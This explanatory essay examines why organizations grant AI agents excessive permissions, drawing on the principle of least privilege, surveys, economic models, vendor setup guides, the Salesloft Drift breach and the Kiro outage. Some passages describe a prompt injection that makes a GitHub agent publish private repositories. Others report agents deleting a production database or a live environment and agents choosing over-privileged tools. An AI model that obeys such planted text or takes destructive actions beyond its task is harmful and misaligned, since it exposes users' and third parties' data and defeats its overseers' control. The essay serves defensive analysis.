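# Why Organizations Give AI Agents Too Much Access: The Commercial Pressures and What Could Reverse Them

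## What permissions an AI agent holds and when they are excessive

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as running commands, editing files or sending email. To act inside a company's systems, it needs permissions, each of which allows an operation on a particular resource, such as writing to one code repository (a project's store of code). Companies and public bodies that deploy agents often give them far more permissions than their tasks require. Much of the reason is commercial, because the people who benefit when an agent works immediately may not be the ones who bear the consequences when it goes wrong.

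### Where an agent's authority comes from

A language model on its own has access to nothing. The software around it presents credentials to other systems, and those systems treat the agent as whoever the credentials belong to. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) distinguishes authority that a user delegates to an agent acting on their behalf from authority that an organization issues to the agent's own identity.

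In practice, AI agents get their permissions in several ways. An agent may work under an employee's login, which lets it do whatever the employee can do. It may run under a shared service account, which an organization creates for several programs to use. It may hold a token, a digital key that gives access to an account or service without a password. A token's scope, the set of operations and resources it covers, can be much narrower than the permissions of the account behind it, though often nobody narrows it. The organization can also create an identity for that one agent and attach permissions to it.

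*More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports on a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Of their organizations, 52% used workload identities (identities for software) for agents, 43% relied on shared service accounts, and 31% let agents operate under human users' identities. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some organizations evidently use more than one method. *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* (Alger, 2026) quotes Randolph Barr, the security chief of the vendor Cequence, who says organizations "constantly" fail to check whether an agent runs on access that someone defined for it or inherited the permissions of whoever created it.

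For Parkinson and colleagues, an agent's effective authority is everything it can cause to happen, directly or through any credential or tool it can reach. An agent with no permission to delete files can still delete them if one of its tools runs under an account that has that permission. An agent's permissions are therefore seldom all written down in one place.

### The rule of least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing protection into computers. One of them, least privilege, requires every program and every user to work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". An agent's permissions are excessive when they go beyond that set. The main reason the paper gives for the rule is that it limits the damage from an accident or error. The rule also makes misuse of a privilege easier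 to investigate, because investigators need to audit only the programs that had it.

A related principle, fail-safe defaults, starts with no access and requires a reason to add any. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that a mistake which refuses access is noticed quickly, while one which allows access may go unnoticed in normal use. Likewise, if someone setting up an AI agent grants too little access, the agent stops working and a colleague complains that afternoon, but excess access may go unnoticed because the agent still works.

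They did not regard any of this as an absolute rule. They saw a violation as a sign of possible trouble and a reason to review that part of the design, though a reviewer might conclude that the trouble did not matter.

Parkinson and colleagues show how far an ordinary set-up can depart from the rule. A coding assistant connects to GitHub, where programmers store and share code, through GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (a standard way for agents to find and call tools). The user gives it a "classic" personal access token with the "repo" scope. That token gives the agent roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can change things, and they work in any repository the user can access. The user then asks for a summary of the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository, which requires only two read-only tools and access to that repository.

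In a later simulation in the same paper, the user has 50 repositories. As a rough count, if each of the 40 tools worked on every repository, the agent would hold 2,000 combinations of tool and repository and need two of them.

GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, and the user could have limited one to reading that single repository. But the user's next request is to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and the one after may concern another repository. The narrow token permits neither. The user can keep issuing new tokens, answer approval prompts (requests that a person allow the agent's next action), or avoid these interruptions by handing over the broad token once.

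Which permissions are "necessary" depends on the agent's plan as well as its task. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that an agent chooses among plans that need different permissions. In their example, an assistant preparing a report from approved records can process them locally or send them to an outside service, and only the outside service requires permission to disclose them. The minimum permissions are presumably those needed by the least demanding plan that still does the job, but it may be impossible to identify that plan until the agent has started work.

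### Measuring the excess

In principle, an agent's excess permissions are those it holds minus those it needs. Hardly anyone has a list of needed permissions, so companies that measure the excess subtract permissions used instead. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) calls this difference the "permissions gap". Across more than 500 risk assessments of cloud systems, Microsoft found that identities, meaning the accounts of people and programs, used 1% of the permissions they had. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* (2024) gives a figure of 2%.

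Those percentages are averages that include abandoned accounts. Over 60% of the identities in the 2023 data had used none of their permissions for 90 days. These accounts are a security problem, but they lower the average regardless of how generously people configured the accounts still in use.

Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) has the same feature. Oso, which sells authorization software, and the data security company Cyera examined 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions and found that 96% of the permissions went unused over 90 days. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) adds that in most applications only 4 workers in 100 did anything at all. Those who did act left 83% of their permissions unused, and 83% is the better number to think with. (The published figures are also hard to fit together. If 4% of workers are active and use 17% of their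 permissions, overall use should come out below 1%. To reach 4%, the active workers would have to hold about a quarter of all permissions, or a few busy applications would have to lift the average.)

Automated scripts seem to be over-privileged at least as often as people are. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2022 study of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are scripts that build and test code automatically. In that study, Koishybayev and colleagues classed 99.8% of the workflows as over-privileged.

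However, an unused permission may still be needed. An account that restores backups after a failure, or closes the books once a year, will look idle in most 90-day windows, and an administrator who removes its permissions on that evidence will discover the mistake when the account is next needed. Oso overlooks this distinction in its summary, where it describes workers who accessed 9% of the sensitive data they could reach as having "10× the access they need".

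An agent can also use a permission it did not need, which is a harder problem for anyone who hopes to trim permissions by watching usage logs. Parkinson and colleagues report tests by Yang and colleagues of 11 language-model agents across 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, even though a less powerful one would have sufficed. A usage log would record each of those choices as a permission in use, so the permission would appear justified.

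The result also depends on what is counted. In an example from Oso's *The World Is Overpermissioned. That’s a Problem for AI Agents* (2026), a worker has permission to read all 500 records in a sales database but opens only one. The worker has used 100% of that permission if we count types of operation, but 0.2% if we count records. If the agent read and wrote a little in one repository, the GitHub token would score fairly well by type of operation, but that count would miss the token's worst feature, its access to every other repository.

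### What organizations report about their agents

The measurements so far cover people's accounts, cloud identities and scripts. Most figures on workplace agents come from surveys, and the companies that paid for the surveys below all sell products for controlling what agents can do. These companies have a reason to prefer alarming questions and summaries, though the answers may still be true.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) is based on a survey of 445 IT and security professionals, conducted in September and November 2025. The Alliance is a non-profit industry body, and the agent-security vendor Zenity financed the project and helped write the questionnaire. In the survey, 53% said agents had exceeded their intended permissions, 8% said agents never did, and 47% reported a security incident involving an agent in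 the past year. Zenity's chief executive then described violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", apparently counting everyone who had not answered "never", although only about half of respondents reported a violation. These reports are relevant but indirect evidence of excessive permissions. Unless an agent breaks through a control, it can exceed what its owners intended only if they granted it more access than they intended.

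Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organizations with at least 1,000 employees. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* contrasts the 94% who were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed with the 33% who gave agents least-privilege access. TechInformed reports that the 94% were "very or somewhat" confident. Besides the 33%, another 38% of respondents gave agents broad standing access but reviewed it periodically, and they could be somewhat confident without contradicting themselves. Still, at least 61% of the sample must have been confident without limiting new agents to the access their tasks required, and the basis for most of that confidence is unclear. In the Alliance's January survey, which the identity vendor Aembit paid for, 74% said agents often receive more access than necessary. Perhaps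 respondents judge agents in general more harshly than their own.

A research company telephoned 205 infrastructure security leaders in December 2025 for *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), published by the access-control vendor Teleport. Organizations with over-privileged AI systems had a 76% incident rate, compared with 17% for those with least-privilege controls. In its press release, Teleport (2026) said that over-privileged systems "drive" the higher rate.

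Teleport's data cannot show that broad permissions cause incidents. It compared organizations at a single point in time, and heavy use of AI would by itself produce both more broad grants and more incidents. Its other results fit this explanation. Organizations confident in their AI deployments reported incidents at 72%, against 33% for the rest, and confidence itself is unlikely to cause incidents. The causation could also run backwards, if an incident prompts a company to review its permissions and find them too broad. Overall, 59% of organizations reported incidents, but this figure includes the 24% of all organizations that suspected an incident and could not prove it.

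It is unclear what separates the two groups. For incident rates of 76% and 17% to average 59%, about 71% of the sample must be in the over-privileged group. That is close to the 70% who said their AI systems had more access than a human in the same role would get, so "over-privileged" may well mean "more than a person would get" rather than "more than the task requires". The careful group would then contain about 60 organizations, of which about ten had incidents. Least privilege probably does reduce incidents, or at least their size, but the reason to think so is that it limits what an agent can do, not this comparison.

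### Why idle permissions matter more in an agent's hands

Excess permissions have long been tolerable because people rarely use them. A sales clerk who can export the whole customer database usually doesn't, because the clerk has no reason to, may not know the function exists, and doesn't want to risk being fired. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that an AI agent will make full use of an identity with excess permissions, at machine speed and with no person pausing to consider each step.

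An agent can run through dormant permissions within seconds once something triggers it, but the evidence doesn't show that agents use their access "to its full extent." Oso and Cyera measured people, and Oso labels its picture of an agent reading 100% of the reachable records as illustrative. An agent that someone asks to summarize issues will normally leave most of its 2,000 combinations unused too. A mistake or a sentence written by a stranger is enough to trigger an agent. In one mistake that Oso lists, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database.

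Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads, meant to make it follow an outsider's instructions. It works because the model receives its user's request and the email or web page it is reading as one body of text, and does not reliably distinguish the two. Parkinson and colleagues describe how such an attack, reported by Invariant Labs in May 2025, works on the GitHub set-up above. An attacker puts instructions in a public repository. The agent reads them while working, uses the user's token to open the user's private repositories, and publishes the contents. GitHub's access checks allow every step because the token covers every operation.

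*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which an attacker uses untrusted text to act with the user's authority. The paper classes it as a form of the "confused deputy", an old security problem in which an intermediary uses its powers for someone who has no right to them. Least privilege does not prevent anyone from fooling the agent, but with a read-only token for one repository, the fooled agent would have had no private code to open. The attack also shows a limit of counting permissions. It required private data, untrusted text and a channel to the outside, a combination that the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta". Three permissions can be enough to create this combination, which an agent with two hundred may lack.

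Some practitioners argue that AI agents add little new risk, as Cosgrove (2026) does in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*. Centric Consulting's *AI Agents Aren't Creating Security Problems, They're Revealing Them* describes how excess access builds up: organizations copy permissions from one employee to the next, people change jobs and keep their old access, and colleagues share files "temporarily" and never review them. These practitioners are largely right about the origin of the excess, since Microsoft's 1% dates from 2023 and the GitHub workflow count from 2022, before most organizations had agents.

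But Centric Consulting also concedes that agents remove the friction that used to keep sensitive information hard to find, and that friction provided much of the protection. An organization could live with a badly configured account as long as its owner was busy, incurious and hard to trick on a large scale. Some of the excess is also new. Seven in ten of Teleport's respondents gave AI systems more access than they would give a person doing the same work. Old service accounts may explain part of that, but many of these grants must be recent decisions, made for reasons related to who benefits from broad access and who bears the risk.

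## Who gains from broad access and who bears the losses

As the GitHub example showed, broader permissions can make an AI agent both more useful and more dangerous. For society as a whole, widening access is worthwhile as long as the next permission adds more value than expected loss (the probability of a loss multiplied by its size). But nobody decides for society as a whole, and a company with a say will favor more access until its own gain from the next permission equals its share of the expected loss that permission adds.

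Let b(x) be one party's gain when the agent has breadth of access x, s that party's share of any loss, and L(x) the total expected loss. The party stops widening access where b′(x) = s × L′(x). The best level of access for all parties combined is where their marginal gains add up to L′(x). A party therefore wants too much access whenever it receives a larger share of the added gains than of the added losses.

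### A hypothetical grant

Suppose a company is deciding whether to give a coding agent a token for all of its repositories instead of a few. Broad access adds $200,000 a year in value, of which $80,000 goes to the vendor in fees and $120,000 to the company in saved work. It also raises the yearly chance of a $10 million loss from 1% to 4%, which adds $300,000 to the yearly expected loss. Of any such loss, 10% would fall on the vendor, 50% on the company and 40% on third parties, such as customers whose data leaks.

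| | Added gain per year | Share of loss | Added expected loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | $80,000 | 10% | $30,000 | +$50,000 |
| Deploying organization | $120,000 | 50% | $150,000 | −$30,000 |
| Third parties | $0 | 40% | $120,000 | −$120,000 |
| Everyone | $200,000 | 100% | $300,000 | −$100,000 |

The broad grant costs the parties a combined $100,000 a year, but the vendor still has good reason to push for it. At a fixed price, the vendor would refuse only if it bore more than 80/300 (about 27%) of the loss.

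A deployer that knew the true risk would refuse. But if it sees only half of the added risk, it thinks the chance of a loss rises to 2.5% and expects to bear $75,000. That leaves an expected net gain of $45,000, so it accepts. A much smaller mistake would also lead it to accept, because it breaks even when it believes the chance is 3.4% and accepts at any lower estimate.

The example treats access as all or nothing, which changes the deployer's decision. Suppose that read access to every repository supplies $120,000 of the value and $60,000 of the expected loss, while write access supplies the other $80,000 of value and $240,000 of loss. If the parties split each part as before, even the deployer that sees half the risk would turn down write access if it were offered separately, because it would gain $48,000 and expect to lose $60,000. If the deployer had to take both or neither, it would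 take both. The classic GitHub token described earlier bundles read and write access in this way.

### Losses that fall on other people

Economists call the third parties' $120,000 an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no say in the decision. Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that perverse incentives cause at least as much computer insecurity as technical shortcomings do. His best evidence comes from how countries handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks' resulting carelessness led to epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security.

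A comparison of four countries can't rule out the effects of other differences between their banking systems. But the American banks' lower spending suggests that bearing the losses made them choose better protections, and that spending more was not enough to help the others.

Anderson also cites an example from the economist Hal Varian. Someone who would happily pay $100 for software to protect their own computer is unlikely to pay even $1 to keep that computer from being used to attack Amazon. By the same logic, a company may guard its own trade secrets from an agent more carefully than its customers' records, unless the law makes it pay for the customers' losses too.

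Moving some of the loss from the deployer to the vendor, as the 27% threshold might suggest, won't help if the two can renegotiate the price. Together they gain $200,000 and bear 60% of the added loss, or $180,000, which leaves them $20,000 to share. If the vendor cuts its fee by $40,000, each comes out $10,000 ahead, even if the deployer sees the whole risk. If each instead bears 30% of the loss, the vendor would lose $10,000 at the old fee and the deployer would gain $30,000, so the deployer can pay the vendor a little more and the grant goes ahead. Moving losses from third parties onto either company can stop the grant, because no fee makes both companies better off once they bear more than two thirds of the loss between them.

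Tsoy (2026) derives a similar result formally in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. In his model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The provider and the firms can each pay for safety training that makes accidents rarer, and they bargain over the fee. The main version puts all the accident costs on the firms. When Tsoy instead splits the same liability between the firms and the provider, the provider charges a higher fee, and safety investment and profits don't change. Increasing the total liability raises safety investment if training can prevent most of the accident costs, but otherwise it may lower investment by reducing the profits that pay for it.

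Tsoy's main results are more encouraging about deployers than the worked example. Competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. The provider may invest too little, because its work makes every customer safer but bargaining over fees gives it only part of the benefit.

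These results depend on firms bearing accident costs and knowing what those costs are. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and his main welfare measure leaves out direct harm to consumers, which he adds only in an appendix. He also studies safety training rather than permissions. The bargaining result probably applies best to permissions, because it requires only two companies that can adjust a price.

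Bargaining can also weaken a vendor's reasons to reduce risk. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models a user, an agent vendor and the platform where the user has an account, such as an online shop. The three split what they create according to the Shapley value, a formula that pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which they could have joined. The vendor pays the whole cost of making its agent safer but receives only one third of the value of the reduced risk, so it reduces risk less than would be best for everyone.

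Even that is generous to vendors, because Zhang and Xu subtract harm to outsiders from the sum that the three parties divide, as though the three had to pay for it. A vendor that bore a third of the losses would refuse the grant in the worked example, because a third is more than 27%.

Zhang and Xu compare three rules for who controls an agent's use of an account. In their simulation, welfare falls 19.5% short of the ideal when the platform decides, 17.5% short when the user decides, and 9.5% short when only agents that meet a certified risk standard have protected access. They present these figures as illustrations, not estimates.

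Moving from user control to certification raises welfare by 0.87 units, but only about 0.02 of that comes from lower expected harm. Nearly all the rest comes from higher investment and the output it produces, because the model uses a single variable for both the agent's capability and its compliance with safety requirements, which makes a more capable agent automatically safer. Broad permissions add risk along with capability, so the simulation offers little guidance on how widely to grant them.

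### Quality that buyers cannot see

A careful vendor could try to profit from safety by charging more for a more restricted agent. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains why this can fail. Owners of used cars know whether their cars are good, but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average quality of cars on sale then falls, and buyers will pay even less.

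In Akerlof's numerical version, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has quality 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay 1. The same happens at every other price, so nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

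Anderson applies this argument to security products, and it fits agents fairly well. A buyer can see in an afternoon whether an agent finishes its tasks, but not how likely someone is to trick it months later. If narrow permissions cost a vendor $30,000 per customer to build and save each customer $150,000 in expected losses, customers should be glad to pay for them. But if a rival can make the same security claims without doing the work, customers can't tell which claims are true and have no reason to pay the first vendor more.

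Akerlof's model fits this case imperfectly, because his buyers know that average quality is poor and protect themselves by offering less. The deployer that sees only half the risk is instead too optimistic, which is perhaps a more common failure with new technology.

Akerlof also assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell, whereas vendors may not know how often their agents will fail. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) finds that it has become harder to test models' safety reliably before release, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use. After release, though, vendors could learn how often their agents fail much faster than their customers could. A customer with a 4% yearly chance of a loss should expect one about every 25 years. A vendor with 1,000 such customers would see about 40 losses a year, if the customers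 reported them.

A customer could also pay somebody to check an agent's work. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while the cost of checking the work depends on people's wages and experience, and on how long mistakes take to show. More and more tasks therefore become cheap to hand to an agent but too expensive to check. Deployers will hand over these tasks anyway if they bear only part of the harm, and the smaller their part, the less they spend on checking. One deployer's checking also produces tools and knowledge that help others, which gives each deployer another reason to check too little.

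In the worked example, an audit that revealed the true risk would lead the deployer to refuse the broad grant. That would save the deployer $30,000 a year and everyone together $100,000. If the audit cost $60,000 a year, it would be worth doing overall, but the deployer wouldn't pay for it.

Catalini and colleagues do not measure either cost, and they only sketch the argument that deployers check too little. Their theory also applies better to checking an agent's work than to checking its permissions. An expert may need days to check a month of an agent's output, but reading the scope of a single token takes minutes, and ordinary software can do it. Checking permissions is harder when an agent can reach several accounts and nobody has a full list of them. Even so, permissions are probably among the cheaper things to verify about an agent, so cost is unlikely to be the whole reason if organizations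 don't check them.

### Shipping first and securing later

Even a vendor that knows how to build narrow permissions may have reason to postpone them. Software is expensive to write and almost free to copy. It often becomes more valuable as more people use it, and switching to another product can be costly. Anderson argues that these conditions tend to produce dominant firms, so entering the market early is very valuable. He concludes that "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" can be a perfectly rational rule to follow.

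His example from Windows NT resembles the problem with agents. The operating system had access controls, but they were often irrelevant because most applications ran with administrator privilege or needed dangerously powerful services. Strict controls would have made work harder for application developers, and Microsoft needed those developers because their applications attracted customers. A company that wants other firms to connect their products to its agent has a similar reason to avoid strict permission checks.

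A head start can also push the threshold far above 27%. Suppose broad access in the first year wins the vendor a customer worth $80,000 a year for three years, and the vendor narrows the access after the first year. Ignoring interest, the vendor gains $240,000 for one year of added risk, so it would refuse only if it bore more than 80% of the loss.

This argument holds only if customers find it hard to leave and the vendor later narrows access. An agent that connects to other software through a standard protocol may be easier to replace than Windows was, in which case a careless first version might only help the next vendor. And by version 3, customers may have built their daily work around the broad token, so withdrawing it would disrupt that work.

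### When broad access is worth the risk

Broad access can be the right choice even when everyone's losses count. In the worked example, total gains equal total expected losses if the possible loss is about $6.7 million instead of $10 million, or if the chance of it rises to 3% instead of 4%. If good backups and a quick way to cut off the agent reduce the possible loss to $2 million, the added expected loss falls to $60,000 and broad access produces a net gain of $140,000 a year. Third parties still have an expected loss of $24,000, but the two companies could compensate them and keep most of the gain.

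How much access an agent should have therefore depends on what can go wrong. If an agent damages a disposable copy of a database, someone can make another copy. If it wrongly edits a file with a saved history, someone can restore the old version. But nobody can take back a customer's medical record once it is public. Access can also be too narrow. An agent that lacks a permission it needs may fail at its task, and an organization that ignores this risk will restrict its agents too much.

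The other argument for leaving the matter to the market is that vendors care about their reputations. For the vendor in the worked example to refuse, each incident would have to cost it about $2.7 million. Its 10% share accounts for $1 million, so the other $1.7 million would have to come from lost business, equivalent to about 21 customers staying away for a year. For a vendor with 1,000 customers, that is about 2%, which seems plausible after a serious and well-publicized leak. Akerlof also expected that private institutions might arise to help buyers judge quality, though he warned that they could concentrate power.

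An incident hurts a vendor's reputation only if other customers hear about it and blame the vendor. The deploying organization may prefer to keep quiet, and the vendor can reply that the customer chose the permissions. In Tsoy's model, the reputational damage falls on the firms that use the language model, not on its provider. Anderson observes that managers often buy products they know to be poor from well-known suppliers, because this makes them less likely to be fired if something goes wrong. A large vendor can therefore keep such customers even with a mediocre safety record.

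Concern for their reputation probably restrains vendors when failures are frequent, public and easy to trace, as when an agent deletes a customer's own database. It restrains them much less when the failure is a rare leak of other people's data that few people notice, which is also where third parties are likely to bear the largest share of the loss.

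## Sales demonstrations, pilots and adoption targets

The deploying organization in the worked example accepted a bad grant of access because it saw only half of the added risk. The usual way of buying software does little to reveal the other half. A vendor demonstrates the agent, the customer tries it in a pilot (a limited trial on real work), and employees start to rely on it if the pilot goes well. Each stage shows whether the agent works, but rarely whether it would have worked with less access.

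### From demonstration to pilot

An agent that reads a complaint, finds the order, issues a refund and writes to the customer makes a more impressive demonstration than one that can only look up appointments, but it needs permissions in several systems. The vendor can run the demonstration with invented data in a test account, where broad access endangers nobody, so the buyer sees the benefits of that access but not the risks. This is an inference from vendors' incentives. There is little public evidence about the access vendors use in demonstrations, or about its effect on what buyers later grant.

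There is better evidence on how trials are set up, because vendors publish instructions for connecting their products. The examples below all involve Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Some of the products are sales tools or connectors, not agents, but an agent needs the same kinds of permissions to work with those records.

Backstory's *Salesforce Integration User Permissions* recommends giving the product's account the System Administrator profile, which carries Salesforce's highest level of administrative privileges. Customers who prefer a custom profile have to switch on five system permissions individually. Backstory also recommends permission to view all data. Customers whose security policies forbid this can follow a narrower alternative, but they are then responsible for troubleshooting certain failures. One permission on the list, to create sales leads,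 is "reserved for future enhancements", so the product doesn't need it yet.

Field Nation says that connecting its product to Salesforce through an administrator's account takes about 5 minutes, while setting up a dedicated account with narrower permissions takes about 25. If someone steals the credentials, the administrator's account exposes the customer's entire Salesforce system, while the dedicated account exposes only the types of record the product uses. Field Nation recommends the administrator's account for test systems and one-off tests, and the dedicated account for all production environments (the live systems a business depends on).

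That is sensible advice, but it gives whoever runs a pilot a reason to start with the administrator's account. Somebody then has to spend 25 minutes replacing a connection that already works. That time is trivial next to the losses in the worked example, so labor is probably not the main obstacle. The person who does the work sees no improvement from it and may break something.

Some vendors don't let customers start with narrower access. Before completing a company-wide connection, Unify checks that the Salesforce account can read, create, edit and delete accounts, contacts, leads and opportunities, and can view and modify every record of those types. Planhat requires access to all its required data types, even those the customer isn't synchronizing, because its software checks them all when it loads. At least in Planhat's case, the extra access is due to how the vendor built the product,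 not the customer's task.

Vendors may also recommend more access than their products need. Vik (2025), in *OAuth Scopes app permission for SF users into using an OAuth-connected app*, a post on Adobe's customer forum, reported that the connection between Salesforce and Adobe's Marketo worked with two scopes, though the instructions recommended granting all of them. This is one customer's report, and one of the two scopes, for managing user data, sounds broad. Chili Piper, by contrast, advises customers not to grant permission to modify all data and recommends permissions for particular types of record. These few examples don't show how common either practice is, but Chili Piper's advice suggests that a vendor can ask for less access and still sell a working product.

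### Why the pilot's settings survive

Once the pilot succeeds, somebody has to decide whether to narrow the agent's access before more people depend on it. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers by Illumio, which sells software for containing intrusions. Of the respondents, 62% agreed they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards, and 70% said they now let AI take actions that would have required a person's approval a year earlier.

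The survey also asked respondents to name their two main controls for AI. Explicitly defining what an agent may do came last, chosen by about a quarter, even though most respondents agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But an organization may well define its agents' permissions without considering this one of its two main controls. The limit of two choices also lowers the average share, which would be only 33% if the list had six controls.

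Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio vice president, told Zorz that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful. Organizations therefore plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, he said, "but that day rarely comes." This is the account of one executive whose company sells a remedy, and the survey figures don't cover what happened to any pilot's permissions.

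His explanation is still convincing because it fits Saltzer and Schroeder's point that people notice missing access much sooner than excess access. A pilot can even make permissions harder to narrow, because it shows that the agent works with its current permissions but doesn't test whether it would work with fewer.

The Enterprise Management Associates survey described earlier provides some indirect support. According to Alger's summary, about 29% of respondents did not use least privilege and reviewed access rarely or never. In that group, access granted for a pilot could easily last as long as the agent does.

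### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors and find potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, connected it to those companies' Salesforce systems through OAuth, a standard that lets one service use a token to access another. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that Salesloft held these tokens. Installing the chatbot therefore made the safety of a company's customer records depend on Salesloft's security, though the company probably didn't think of it that way.

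Attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, they then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from about August 8 until at least August 18, the attackers exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems and searched it for passwords and keys to other services. They also used tokens from Drift's email product to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on August 20.

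The attackers used the chatbot's tokens directly and didn't need to trick it, so better behavior by the AI would have made no difference. What they could take depended on the access each customer had given Drift.

SlashID's *Access tokens strike again, the Salesloft Drift breach* (2025) lists the permissions Drift requested inside Salesforce. Drift could read, create and edit support cases, contacts and leads, and view every record of those types. It could also view, but not change, every account, marketing campaign and sales opportunity. SlashID doesn't say where the list comes from, and neither SlashID nor Larsen and colleagues name the exact OAuth scopes. The attackers also retrieved lists of Salesforce users, which the permissions SlashID describes don't cover, so at least some of the tokens gave more access than those permissions.

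SlashID says Drift created and updated leads and contacts in Salesforce and recorded chats and meetings, though its wording leaves room for other functions. None of the listed tasks obviously requires reading every support case. Harpal Harika, security chief of the payments company REPAY, writes in *The Salesloft Drift OAuth Supply-Chain Attack* (2025) that the access went "far beyond chatbot needs" and that companies often grant such access and then forget about it. SlashID partly blames services whose scopes are too coarse to grant only what an app needs. That explanation is weaker here because a Salesforce administrator can set permissions separately for each type of record, as Backstory's narrower option does.

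Google's Austin Larsen told CyberScoop of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". Harika writes that more than 700 organizations had data exposed, but Google's figure counts possible victims. By early September, The Hacker News (2025) had counted 22 companies that confirmed an impact. The true number is probably well above 22, since companies are usually slow to announce breaches.

One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed account. It used Drift to let visitors to its website contact it. The attackers entered Cloudflare's Salesforce system on August 12 and requested a list of every type of record there. On August 17 they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare learned of the theft on August 23, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it. Customers sometimes paste tokens into support cases when asking for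 help, and Cloudflare then found 104 tokens for its own services in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

Narrower permissions would probably have prevented this theft, because Cloudflare lost only support cases. Even if Drift had to open a new case after a chat, it had no evident need to read other customers' cases. Narrower permissions would have helped less at a company that lost contacts and leads, because Drift needed those records to do its job.

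It is unclear from these accounts whether customers first granted the access for a pilot. The breach did lead one customer, Cloudflare, to reconsider the access it had granted. Cloudflare disconnected every outside product from its Salesforce system, then reconnected them with new credentials and stricter controls. It now advises other companies not to give vendors administrator accounts.

### Adoption targets and the Kiro outage

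Pressure to grant access also comes from inside the deploying organization. In an Economist Enterprise survey reported by AAP, 90% of more than 800 business decision-makers whose organizations use agents said they were deploying them faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them. Rubrik, a data security company, supported the research. Some employers also set a target for how many of their staff use AI.

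Amazon reportedly had an adoption target for AI coding tools when an outage hit its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in December 2025. The company had introduced Kiro, an AI coding agent that it also sells to other companies, that July. According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and steered them towards Kiro over rival tools. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that managers closely tracked adoption.

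The *Financial Times* reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro make certain changes, and the agent decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on, which interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the people operating them and gave the tools the same permissions as their operators. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required. A senior employee called this outage and an earlier one involving AI "small but entirely foreseeable".

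Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on) with "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also called it "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute is about which part of the company it affected.

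According to the newspaper, the cause was a decision to let an agent act with an engineer's full permissions and no second approval. Giving agents narrower permissions than their operators and having someone check their riskier changes would address that. Amazon said the cause was a badly configured role, which would need correcting whether a person or an agent uses it. Excess permissions are part of the cause in both accounts, and a larger part in Amazon's.

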